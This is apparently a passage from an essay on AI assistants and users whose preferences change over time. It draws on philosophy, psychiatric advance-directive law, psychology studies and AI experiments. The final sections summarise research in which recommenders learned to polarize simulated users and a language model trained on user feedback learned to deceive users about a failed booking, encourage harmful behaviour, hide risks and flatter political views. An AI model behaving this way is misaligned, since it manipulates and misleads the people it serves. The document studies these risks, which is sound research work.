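| Precommitment | Initial-reward | Why the first self should prevail after a real change of mind |
| Present-aim Theory | Re-planning | How to serve one person at several ages |
| Temporal neutrality about desires | Every self scores the whole plan, with equal weight | Whether selves the agent creates should count |
| Weighted selves | Depends on the weights | How large the weights should be |
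| Bykvist's prudence | Real-time-reward or final-reward | Whether it matters how someone came to like their life |
| "As judged by themselves" | Final-reward, with an idealized judge | What to do when the intervention creates the judge |
| Aspiration | Later preferences the person is already working towards | People who have no such aspiration |
| Adaptive preferences and legitimate change | None; they disqualify some selves | How to choose among the remaining selves |

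### What the examples can establish

These theories rest largely on examples, and one convincing example can refute a general rule. If the man who has lost interest in Venice may stop paying, we can't require everyone to give all their past desires equal weight. His case doesn't show that past desires never count, and Blandine's case suggests that they sometimes may.

People can also agree about what someone should do and disagree about why. Pettigrew considers Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people think he shouldn't call one. Parfit and James Griffin took cases like this to show that past values still count. Richard Brandt, who denied that past values count, suggested that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal" and that we can ignore it. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed at all,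 and that fear is tempting him to act against them. These explanations all imply that Bill shouldn't call the priest, but they would lead to different designs for an assistant.

Pettigrew then changes one feature of the story. Brenda, also an atheist, is moved by Michelangelo's Pietà on a visit to Rome and finds God while she believes she has many years to live. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Most people will think it permissible for her to call one, although her past atheism counts against it as much as Bill's does. The comparison suggests that the answer depends on whether the request comes from a real change of values or from passing fear, though an assistant at the bedside would hear the same request in both cases.

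## Overriding one self for the sake of another

If an assistant refuses the dying Bill's request to call his priest, it overrides his current wishes for the sake of the atheist he used to be. Paternalism usually involves two people, such as a doctor who decides what is good for a patient. Here the dying man and the atheist are both Bill, so it is less clear whether the refusal is paternalism or Bill governing his own life.

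Each way of scoring plans can override a different self. The initial-reward objective overrides people who have changed their minds, including Alice if she has thought it over and wants one burger a week. The final-reward objective overrides the present self for the sake of a later self who may never exist unless the agent acts. The real-time-reward objective overrides natural Bob if his later selves gain enough. Re-planning can leave Erin's later self to eat the spicy dinners.

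Doctors, patients and families already face such choices, and some places have laws about them.

### Ulysses contracts

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. A psychiatric Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, works the same way. While well, a person with bipolar disorder might list the early signs of a manic episode and the treatment they want when those signs appear, and instruct clinicians to give that treatment even if the person refuses it at the time.

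The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008. According to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, the law requires a check that patients have decision-making capacity when they write the directive. The directive must state when it takes effect, what care the patient wants and how long compulsory treatment may last. Before treatment begins, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorize the treatment.

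The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) requires people to choose, when they sign, whether they will be able to revoke the directive while incapacitated. If someone gave up that right and later refuses to enter hospital, the hospital can admit them under the directive only if two professionals find them incapacitated and no less restrictive setting would do, and for at most 14 days. Patients who ask to leave and act on that wish must be allowed to go, unless separate detention laws apply. If nobody completes the first assessment of capacity within 48 hours of a request, the law treats the person as capable, which favors their current wishes over their earlier ones.

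Under a new law for England and Wales, clinicians must consider a patient's "advance choice document" but don't have to follow it, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

Dutch law gives the earlier self more power to ask for psychiatric treatment than to refuse it. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that Dutch psychiatric directives are designed for consenting to treatment in advance, and that clinicians may override an advance refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. This difference suggests that Dutch law depends partly on a view of what is good for the patient, and not only on which self came first. Germany gives psychiatric refusals the same force as other medical refusals.

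### What patients say afterwards

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a UK survey of 932 people with the condition, 77% of whom thought self-binding was a good idea. Among the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. But 40% of the 65 opponents who gave reasons said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list responded, including carers. The survey asked about self-binding as an idea, so most respondents had probably never tried it.

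van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had signed one, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Many of them valued the control it gave patients and the chance of earlier treatment. Their complaints were mostly practical. A crisis can develop within days, while the courts take longer, and directives go out of date. One patient's directive allowed for a little excitement, which she found hard to distinguish from the start of an episode. Nobody raised the deeper objection that people might have changed their minds. van Melle and colleagues suggest that this objection may not apply in practice, but seven people who chose to sign are too few to establish that.

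There is more evidence on ordinary involuntary admissions. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a "thank you" test, by which a patient's later gratitude justifies the psychiatrist's decision to overrule them, much as a final-reward objective would. The paper also cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or the treatment beneficial. For *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, researchers interviewed 1,353 patients, about two-thirds of the participants, after three months. Of these, 62.6% approved of their admission. Approval was lower among patients who had received forced medication (57.7%, compared with 64.6% for the rest). These patients hadn't bound themselves in advance, so the figures don't measure how well Ulysses contracts work. They do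 suggest that a doctor who counted on gratitude would often be wrong.

### Margo

Someone with advanced dementia can't recover and then say whether the treatment was right, as someone with bipolar disorder usually can. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts the case that dominates this debate. A medical student, Andrew Firlik, met a woman called Margo who had severe dementia and was one of the happiest people he had known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing all but palliative care if she developed dementia. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) discusses what doctors should do if she then gets pneumonia that simple antibiotics would cure.

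In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) defends following a directive that a person's earlier self wrote before dementia. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives, including how they end, by their own values. A person with serious dementia has lost the capacity to revise the plan they made earlier. If we respected people's choices only because they know their own interests best, we would have little reason to follow the directive, since its author had never lived with dementia.

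Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man begs for one while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even if he is sure to be appalled tomorrow. If he begs because an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin would refuse. The man will regret the transfusion in both cases, so the relevant difference must be whether he was capable of changing his mind. Dworkin accepts the harsh consequence that a dementia patient's autonomy requires doctors to deny the patient's pleas for life-saving treatment. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat the patient, such as humanity.

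The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sides with the patient's present self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out two of her arguments. A decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it comes too late to help the earlier self. And if dementia breaks enough psychological connections, the person who signed the directive may no longer exist. Dworkin answers the first argument by distinguishing interests in having pleasant experiences, which do lapse, from interests in what one cares about, which can persist even after death. For example, we can still preserve a dead sailor's boat for his sake.

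In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) argues that healthy people tend to overestimate how bad illness will be, and that patients often adapt to it and forget the values behind their directives. She wants to limit directives rather than abolish them. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

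Agnieszka Jaworska's position lies between theirs. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still value her family but be too confused to act on that value. On Dworkin's view, she has lost her autonomy, so her earlier wishes prevail. Jaworska replies that the woman can still value things, and that her caregivers should supply the practical competence she lacks.

Dworkin's argument gives Alice's assistant no reason to refuse her the burger. She is competent when she orders it, like the Witness who begs in his right mind, so even Dworkin, who defends earlier selves, would let her later choice prevail.

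### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a case in which the later self is fully competent. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from the promise.

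Most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from any promise made to them, whatever its terms. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Alice's first request has the same form, so this view counts against it. But if a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg, begging doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds your judgement.

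The nobleman is thinking clearly, so his wife needs another reason to refuse him. Parfit suggests that she may believe she made her promise to the young man she married. On this view, that man is gone, and nobody else can release her. Her reasoning is intelligible, but it makes whether she should refuse depend on which self she loves. An assistant that Bob started using after his conversion could be loyal to influenced Bob in the same way.

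The example is also more persuasive because of its politics. Suppose the young man had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and who became a socialist at fifty. Many readers who admired the wife's loyalty in the original story would now want her to break her promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues on other grounds that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that it might be hard to live by his view.

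### Tests for Alice's assistant

These debates offer five tests for whether an earlier self may bind a later one. The table applies them to three versions of Alice's order for a burger. In the first, she is very hungry and will regret the order within the hour. In the second, she has thought about it for months. In the third, the assistant has soothed away her worries about her health. Each entry gives the action that follows from using that test alone.

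| Test | Very hungry | Thought it over | Soothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she competent when she made the rule? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| May a competent person revoke it? | Order | Order | Order |
| Did she foresee this change? | Refuse | Order | Order |
| Does the new wish survive a delay? | Refuse | Order | Order |
| Did the assistant cause the change? | Order | Order | Refuse |

Alice passes the first test unless she made the rule in a panic, perhaps after a frightening diagnosis. But passing shows only that the rule was really her own, and her new order may also be her own.

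Washington State lets anyone with capacity revoke an advance directive, whatever they chose when they signed it. This rule protects a considered change of mind, but it is useless against cravings, because hungry people still have capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that Ulysses contracts, including those for drug cravings, are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Parfit's cigarette example suggests a looser standard of clouded judgement, but someone would then have to decide when hunger clouds a person's judgement.

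The test of foresight comes from Dworkin, who gives a past decision authority only if the person making it considered the situation they are now in. Alice expected cravings, but she probably didn't expect to reconsider, and she certainly didn't expect her assistant to talk her out of her fears. Used alone, this test therefore leaves her unprotected in the version where she most needs protection.

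Delay works well for the burger, because the assistant can wait an hour and ask Alice again without anyone assessing her competence. Hungry Alice will no longer want one, and the Alice who thought it over will get hers an hour late. But a similar delay in treating Margo's pneumonia could kill her. Waiting doesn't help soothed Alice either, since her new wish is stable and the assistant can spend the hour soothing her further.

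Only the last test distinguishes her from the Alice who thought it over. Under Washington law, anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a directive or its revocation resulted from fraud, duress or undue influence can go to court. The word "undue" is essential because an assistant that changes Alice's mind with a correct explanation should still order the burger.

### An assistant that shapes the consent it relies on

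One objection to borrowing these tests is that an AI assistant, unlike a doctor or a spouse, can bring about the later consent it cites as permission.

Doctors and spouses can do this as well. Medication changes how patients think, and a wife has decades to influence her husband. The law usually divides the work among different people. In Washington, the patient's relatives, partner and treating clinicians can't witness a directive, and neither can anyone who would profit from the treatment. A psychologist interviewed by van Melle and colleagues described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians had to check each other's influence on what she wrote. Alice's assistant helps her write the rule, interprets that rule, judges whether she has really changed her mind, and places the order, and there may be nobody to check it.

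Ignoring her later consent wouldn't solve this, because the assistant can influence the rule itself. It could frighten her into a strict diet on the first day and hold her to it afterwards.

Alice could instead name a friend who decides whether a change of mind is her own, and let the rule lapse each month unless she renews it. Dutch directives already have to name a contact person and state how long they are valid. These safeguards would catch a crude attempt to pressure her. They would be weaker against a year of soothing, since Alice would sincerely tell her friend that she had thought it over, and the friend might have been talking to the same assistant.

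How much this matters depends on how tightly the assistant can bind Alice. Two recent papers discuss AI agents as commitment devices, though mainly for commitments between different parties. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that users could escape some commitments by shutting the agent down, and that an agent could misunderstand its user and commit money to something the user opposes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. If Alice's assistant only places orders, she can switch it off and walk to a burger shop, so its refusal is more like a friend's than like Odysseus's ropes. If it also controls her bank card, she may have no easy way to correct it when it misreads her rule.

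## How much people's preferences change, and how well they foresee it

Two of the tests for Alice's rule depend on whether a new wish lasts and whether people foresee such changes, both of which researchers can measure. Most of the evidence comes from studies that didn't involve an AI assistant.

### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and expected years of life gained. There were five sessions of 60 choices each, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

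On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 34% of the time over three sessions and 38% over five. People were least consistent on pairs where some facts favored one option and some favored the other.

These percentages combine questions repeated within a session and questions repeated days apart, so they don't measure a rate of change over time. Someone who answers the same question differently a few minutes later probably hasn't changed their view of who deserves a kidney.

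To look for slower changes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then grouped participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were.

| Group | Pattern across sessions | Possible explanations | Judgements to use |
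|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers (196 people) | Relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them | Fatigue, or a view that has settled | Earlier ones if fatigue, later ones if settled |
| Unsteady answers, steady models (55) | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way | A view still forming, or careful thought about each case | Future ones if still forming, otherwise current ones |
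| Unsteady answers and models (153) | Weighed many facts, but changed their relative importance | As above, or careless answers | As above, ignoring the noise |

If a person's answers change only because of noise, an answer from one time is no more reliable than an answer from another. Suppose someone has a fixed view but misreports it 20% of the time. Their latest answer will be wrong 20% of the time, while the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if they really changed their mind after the third answer, the majority will still reflect their old view.

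Inconsistency also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained neural networks on each participant's choices, one type made errors 16 percentage points more often for people with unsteady answers and models than for people with steady ones. The difference was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's choices together. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person might give differently next time.

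Errors that grow over time are better evidence of real change. For three of the four training sessions, networks trained on that session alone became less accurate in the least steady group as participants made more choices. Noise alone would have made them equally inaccurate throughout. But growing fatigue could also produce this pattern.

The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and recommend also collecting people's reasons, though their own data suggest some caution about this. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched actual choices least well in the groups with steady answers, probably because people listed facts they had hardly used.

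The participants were also members of the public making imaginary decisions over about a week, and answering 60 comparisons per session may have helped form the views the comparisons were meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them.

### The end-of-history illusion

Over longer periods, the best-known claim is that people recognize how much they have changed but expect to change little in the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, reported this pattern in studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most recruited through the website of a French television show.

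In the study of preferences, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favorite music, food, hobby and type of vacation. Some then reported whether each had been different ten years earlier, and the others predicted whether each would be different in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. People predicted fewer changes than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50.

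In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay to indulge their present tastes in the future, although some participants may have expected ticket prices to rise.

According to the journalist David Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that people can answer "no change" to every question and still expect to change. Suppose each of the five preferences independently has a 30% chance of changing. "No change" is then the best guess for each one, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change.

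A follow-up partly answers this. The researchers asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, without mentioning specific traits, and again people expected less change than older people remembered. But one result from the preference study supports Ellenberg. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the researchers reduced these answers to two categories. The standardized effect was 0.19 with two categories but 0.06 on the full scale, as one would expect if many people who answered "the same" were unsure.

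Another objection is that the original studies relied on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that data on actual change would have made the claim easier to believe. The original paper does include such data for personality. On a measure where 1 means no change, 3,808 Americans tested about ten years apart scored 0.52. The French participants' memories scored 0.51 and their predictions 0.65, which suggests that the memories were accurate and the predictions were not. However, the Americans and the French took different personality tests.

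### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared the same people's predicted, measured and remembered change. It followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, participants underestimated how much they would change by 0.72 standard deviations. They also underestimated how much they had changed, by 0.51 standard deviations, so memory was a poor measure of actual change too.

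Participants were especially bad at predicting declines. In the year-long study, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings dropped by an average of 12.3. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 points and gained 13.1.

Some of the apparent underestimation may be noise. People give their predictions and current ratings in the same sitting, while measured change compares ratings made months apart, each with its own random error. Measured change would therefore look larger than predicted change even if nobody had changed. The results give this explanation some support, because the pattern held for every measure except a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the five-item version.

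The same problem affects a dispute over life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019, *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*) used a survey in which 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. They found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and replied that people had underestimated the average size of their changes, whether up or down. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirmed this, finding that people changed by 0.97 points on average but had predicted 0.82. But when Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people in their thirties to fifties had expected too much improvement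 and those in their seventies too much decline.

Both sides' calculations are consistent, but a gap of 0.15 points is small, and random variation in a one-question rating could account for some or all of it. The errors in direction are harder to explain this way, because random variation tends to cancel out in an average. These errors also give designers a reason not to treat people's forecasts of their own satisfaction as a future reward function.

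People also misjudge which parts of themselves are stable. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and they ranked extraversion as the most stable. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90, compared with 0.51 for life satisfaction, which the Americans had expected to change more. These are changes in population averages, and in traits rather than preferences, but they suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on users to say which of their characteristics will never need updating.

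### Projection bias

People can know that their tastes will change and still underestimate by how much. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this as projection bias in 2003. In their model, a person currently in state s′ predicts that having c in a future state s will be worth

(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′),

where u gives the true value in each state. If α is 0, the prediction is accurate. If α is 1, the person assumes that their present taste will last.

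Suppose a burger is worth 10 to Alice when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.25. If she orders a burger while hungry, to eat when she will be full, she expects it to be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, twice its true value. If she bans burgers just after a meal, she expects a burger to be worth only 8 when she is hungry, so she underestimates how hard the ban will be to bear. Projection bias is therefore a reason to give less weight to both her order and her ban.

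Evidence from real purchases supports the idea. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied mail orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* analysed more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles, four-wheel drives or black cars. Weather might also influence buyers by drawing their attention to one feature, without changing what they expect to want later.

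The customers who returned their orders could easily correct their mistake. An AI agent that acts on someone's present taste could offer the same protection by keeping its choices reversible. Erin lacked that protection because she couldn't exchange her ten spicy dinners.

### When people's standards move

Scoring a plan by later preferences requires people to judge their own past, and what they mean by a rating can change over time. Health researchers call this change a "response shift". According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 after a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the course had made them stricter judges of their own dogmatism.

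Their solution was the "then-test". After the course, people rate themselves as they are now, and then re-rate how they were before it. Both ratings should use the same standard, so the difference between them should measure the real change. The difference between the rating they gave before the course and their later rating of that same period measures the shift in their standards.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. His pain improved by three points according to the ratings he gave at the time, but by only one point by his later standard.

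The treatment would get all three points under real-time scoring and one under final scoring. An agent trained to improve patients' current ratings could therefore gain two points by changing how this man uses the scale, without relieving any pain. This is a realistic version of the case in which a changed self scored everything 20 points higher.

The then-test doesn't establish that 6 is the right number. The man may have learned what severe pain is like, which would be later information, or he may have forgotten how bad the first weeks were. The life-satisfaction survey shows how much remembered ratings can differ from ratings given at the time. On the second occasion, participants rated their lives of ten years earlier at 7.45 on average, but the same people had given an average of 7.91 about nine years before. Their current average was 7.98, so they remembered an improvement of about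 half a point, while the ratings they gave at the time show almost none.

Harris and Busseri attribute this to an overly negative view of the past, especially among younger and middle-aged people. Rising standards could also make an earlier life look worse than it felt at the time. Whatever the cause, if a developer asks long-term users whether their lives have improved since they started using an assistant, they may say yes even if the assistant had no effect. To find out whether it helped, the developer would need to compare them with people who didn't use it.

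In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023), Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues found that 130 of 150 studies detected at least one response shift, but only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. In a larger 2024 review with the same main title, Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues estimated the chance of detecting a shift at 30% with the then-test and 14% with statistical models of how patients' answers fit together. The average shift was a modest 0.30 standard deviations, but the reviewers ignored the direction of each shift, so even random differences would have produced an average above zero.

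Some of these shifts involve more than a change in how people use a rating scale. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, describes patients who judged their health by comparison with people who were worse off. Other patients changed their priorities because severe treatment effects forced them to. A patient who has to give up running may be wise to place more value on time with friends. But if an AI agent had caused the limitation, Elster's point about the fox and the grapes would apply.

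### Measuring change without an AI agent

Objectives that use a no-action baseline need an estimate of how people would change if the agent did nothing. These studies are a starting point because the researchers observed change without trying to steer it. But the studies track kidney choices over about a week, personality and values over months, and life satisfaction over decades, and none gives a yearly rate of change for the everyday preferences an assistant would act on, such as what to eat or which news to read.

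They also don't show how much an assistant would add to that change. A developer could find out by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen group, asking everyone the same questions in sessions over a year, and repeating some questions within each session. The repeated questions would show how much of the variation in answers is noise, and the people without the assistant would show how much preferences change anyway. Even then, a difference between the groups would not show whether the assistant had manipulated its users or helped them learn.

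## Experiments with simulated users and trained language models

Testing whether an assistant changes what real people want could take a year, and it would be unethical if the researchers expected the assistant to manipulate them. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly at any moment. But they also have to write the rules for how those preferences change. A simulation can show whether a training method leads an assistant to find and use a way of influencing users, but not whether the same influence would work on real people.

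### Recommenders that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) includes a toy simulation of a news service, much like the one in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment. The simulation assumes that showing an article to one type of user always makes users of that type more interested in its topic, and that their loyalty to the service rises or falls with their interest in the top article. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, so it can raise its score by learning what users like or by making them easier to predict.

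The researchers first trained a small neural network on one click at a time, so training did not reward planning ahead. They then added population-based training, which trains twenty networks and replaces the worst with copies of the best every ten steps. The networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically until only one type remained. The measure of success had not changed, but the selection step could now favor networks whose earlier choices had made later clicks easier to predict.

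Accuracy alone could explain some of this drift, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, so the researchers compared networks of equal accuracy. Selection increased the drift among networks that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. The rules guarantee that users drift under any system, so the finding concerns only the extra drift. The finding held across different settings as long as the service began with a roughly even mix of users and loyalty changed faster than interests.

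A simpler test in the same paper shows how an agent can act for the future when its designers want it to consider only the present. At each step the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step, so an agent that counts only the current step should always defect. Ordinary training produced that behaviour, but population-based training often produced cooperation, even with selection after every step. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit when selection takes place. Q-learning agents, trained without selection, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. Designers who use a one-step horizon to prevent influence therefore can't assume that it will produce short-sighted behaviour.

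The researchers tried rotating the agents among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in the simple test but did not work well in the news service.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. The five simulated users differ in how often they click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into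 polarization on social media.

The recommender learned to exploit the rule. With left-wing users, it mostly spent the first quarter of the session identifying their preferences, and in the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles. It then returned to left-wing articles, which these users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize the centrist, so it recommended what that user already liked. It used the same strategies with users it had not been trained on.

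Whether this increases total clicks depends on the size of the assumed effect. Suppose one right-wing article makes the strong-left user 10% more likely to click on left-wing articles, raising the chance from 40% to 44%. Showing it instead of a left-wing article loses 0.3 clicks on average, but each later left-wing article gets an extra 0.04, so the recommender more than makes up the loss after eight of them. If opposing articles had no effect on people, or made them less partisan, it would never make up the loss.

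Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source that had done best. It earned similar totals, although training repeatedly converged on the polarizing strategy. But about a third of the crude policy's random articles also came from the opposing side, so the comparison doesn't show that a recommender could do as well without polarizing anyone.

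To remove the reward for manipulation, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If a user became interested in politics independently of the system, it would keep recommending too little political content.

### The same recommender scored by different preferences

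In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained several recommenders and scored each by users' preferences at different times. In their simulation, a user's preferences are a direction in a space of content, and items closer to that direction engage the user more. Users tend to choose engaging items, with some randomness. They also gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

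The researchers also assumed that users choose less randomly when their preferences lie near either of two particular directions. Users who choose less randomly engage more, which gives the recommender an incentive to shift people's preferences toward those directions.

Some of the recommenders learned to maximize engagement alone. Others learned to maximize an equally weighted sum of engagement as measured by the user's current, initial and "natural" preferences. Natural preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table gives average totals.

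| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, combined score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, combined score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted engagement system is the best of the four by current preferences and the worst by initial or natural ones. It drove users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted engagement system did the same to a lesser degree. The far-sighted system with the combined score is the worst by current preferences and the best by initial or natural ones. Carroll and colleagues call its loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, a drop that a company would probably notice.

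The researchers didn't train separate systems on initial preferences alone and natural preferences alone, so the table compares ways of scoring a recommender more than it compares objectives. They warn that a system trained only to match initial preferences would try to keep people as they are. Adding the scores together gives some weight to preferences from each moment, but it doesn't settle which moment's preferences should count.

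A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from recorded choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. Its estimates correctly ranked the far-sighted system trained on the combined score above the one trained on engagement alone. But the engagement system's estimated score by natural preferences was 2.05, far above its true score of −1.09, so a designer who looked at that estimate alone would have missed the problem.

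Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would manipulate people, and that this may not be true of real settings. Their method also needs an accurate rule for how people choose, given their preferences. They add that their simulated preferences explain moment-to-moment choices but don't capture long-term preferences well.

### Language models trained to please simulated users

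A recommender can influence people only through what it selects, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations with the current model and trained it towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones. The model already had safety training, so almost all of its early replies were harmless.

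The experiment covered four kinds of conversation.

| Situation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
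| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user's good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared when the researchers trained larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

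Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded such encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users did not reward it and had backgrounds suggesting independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

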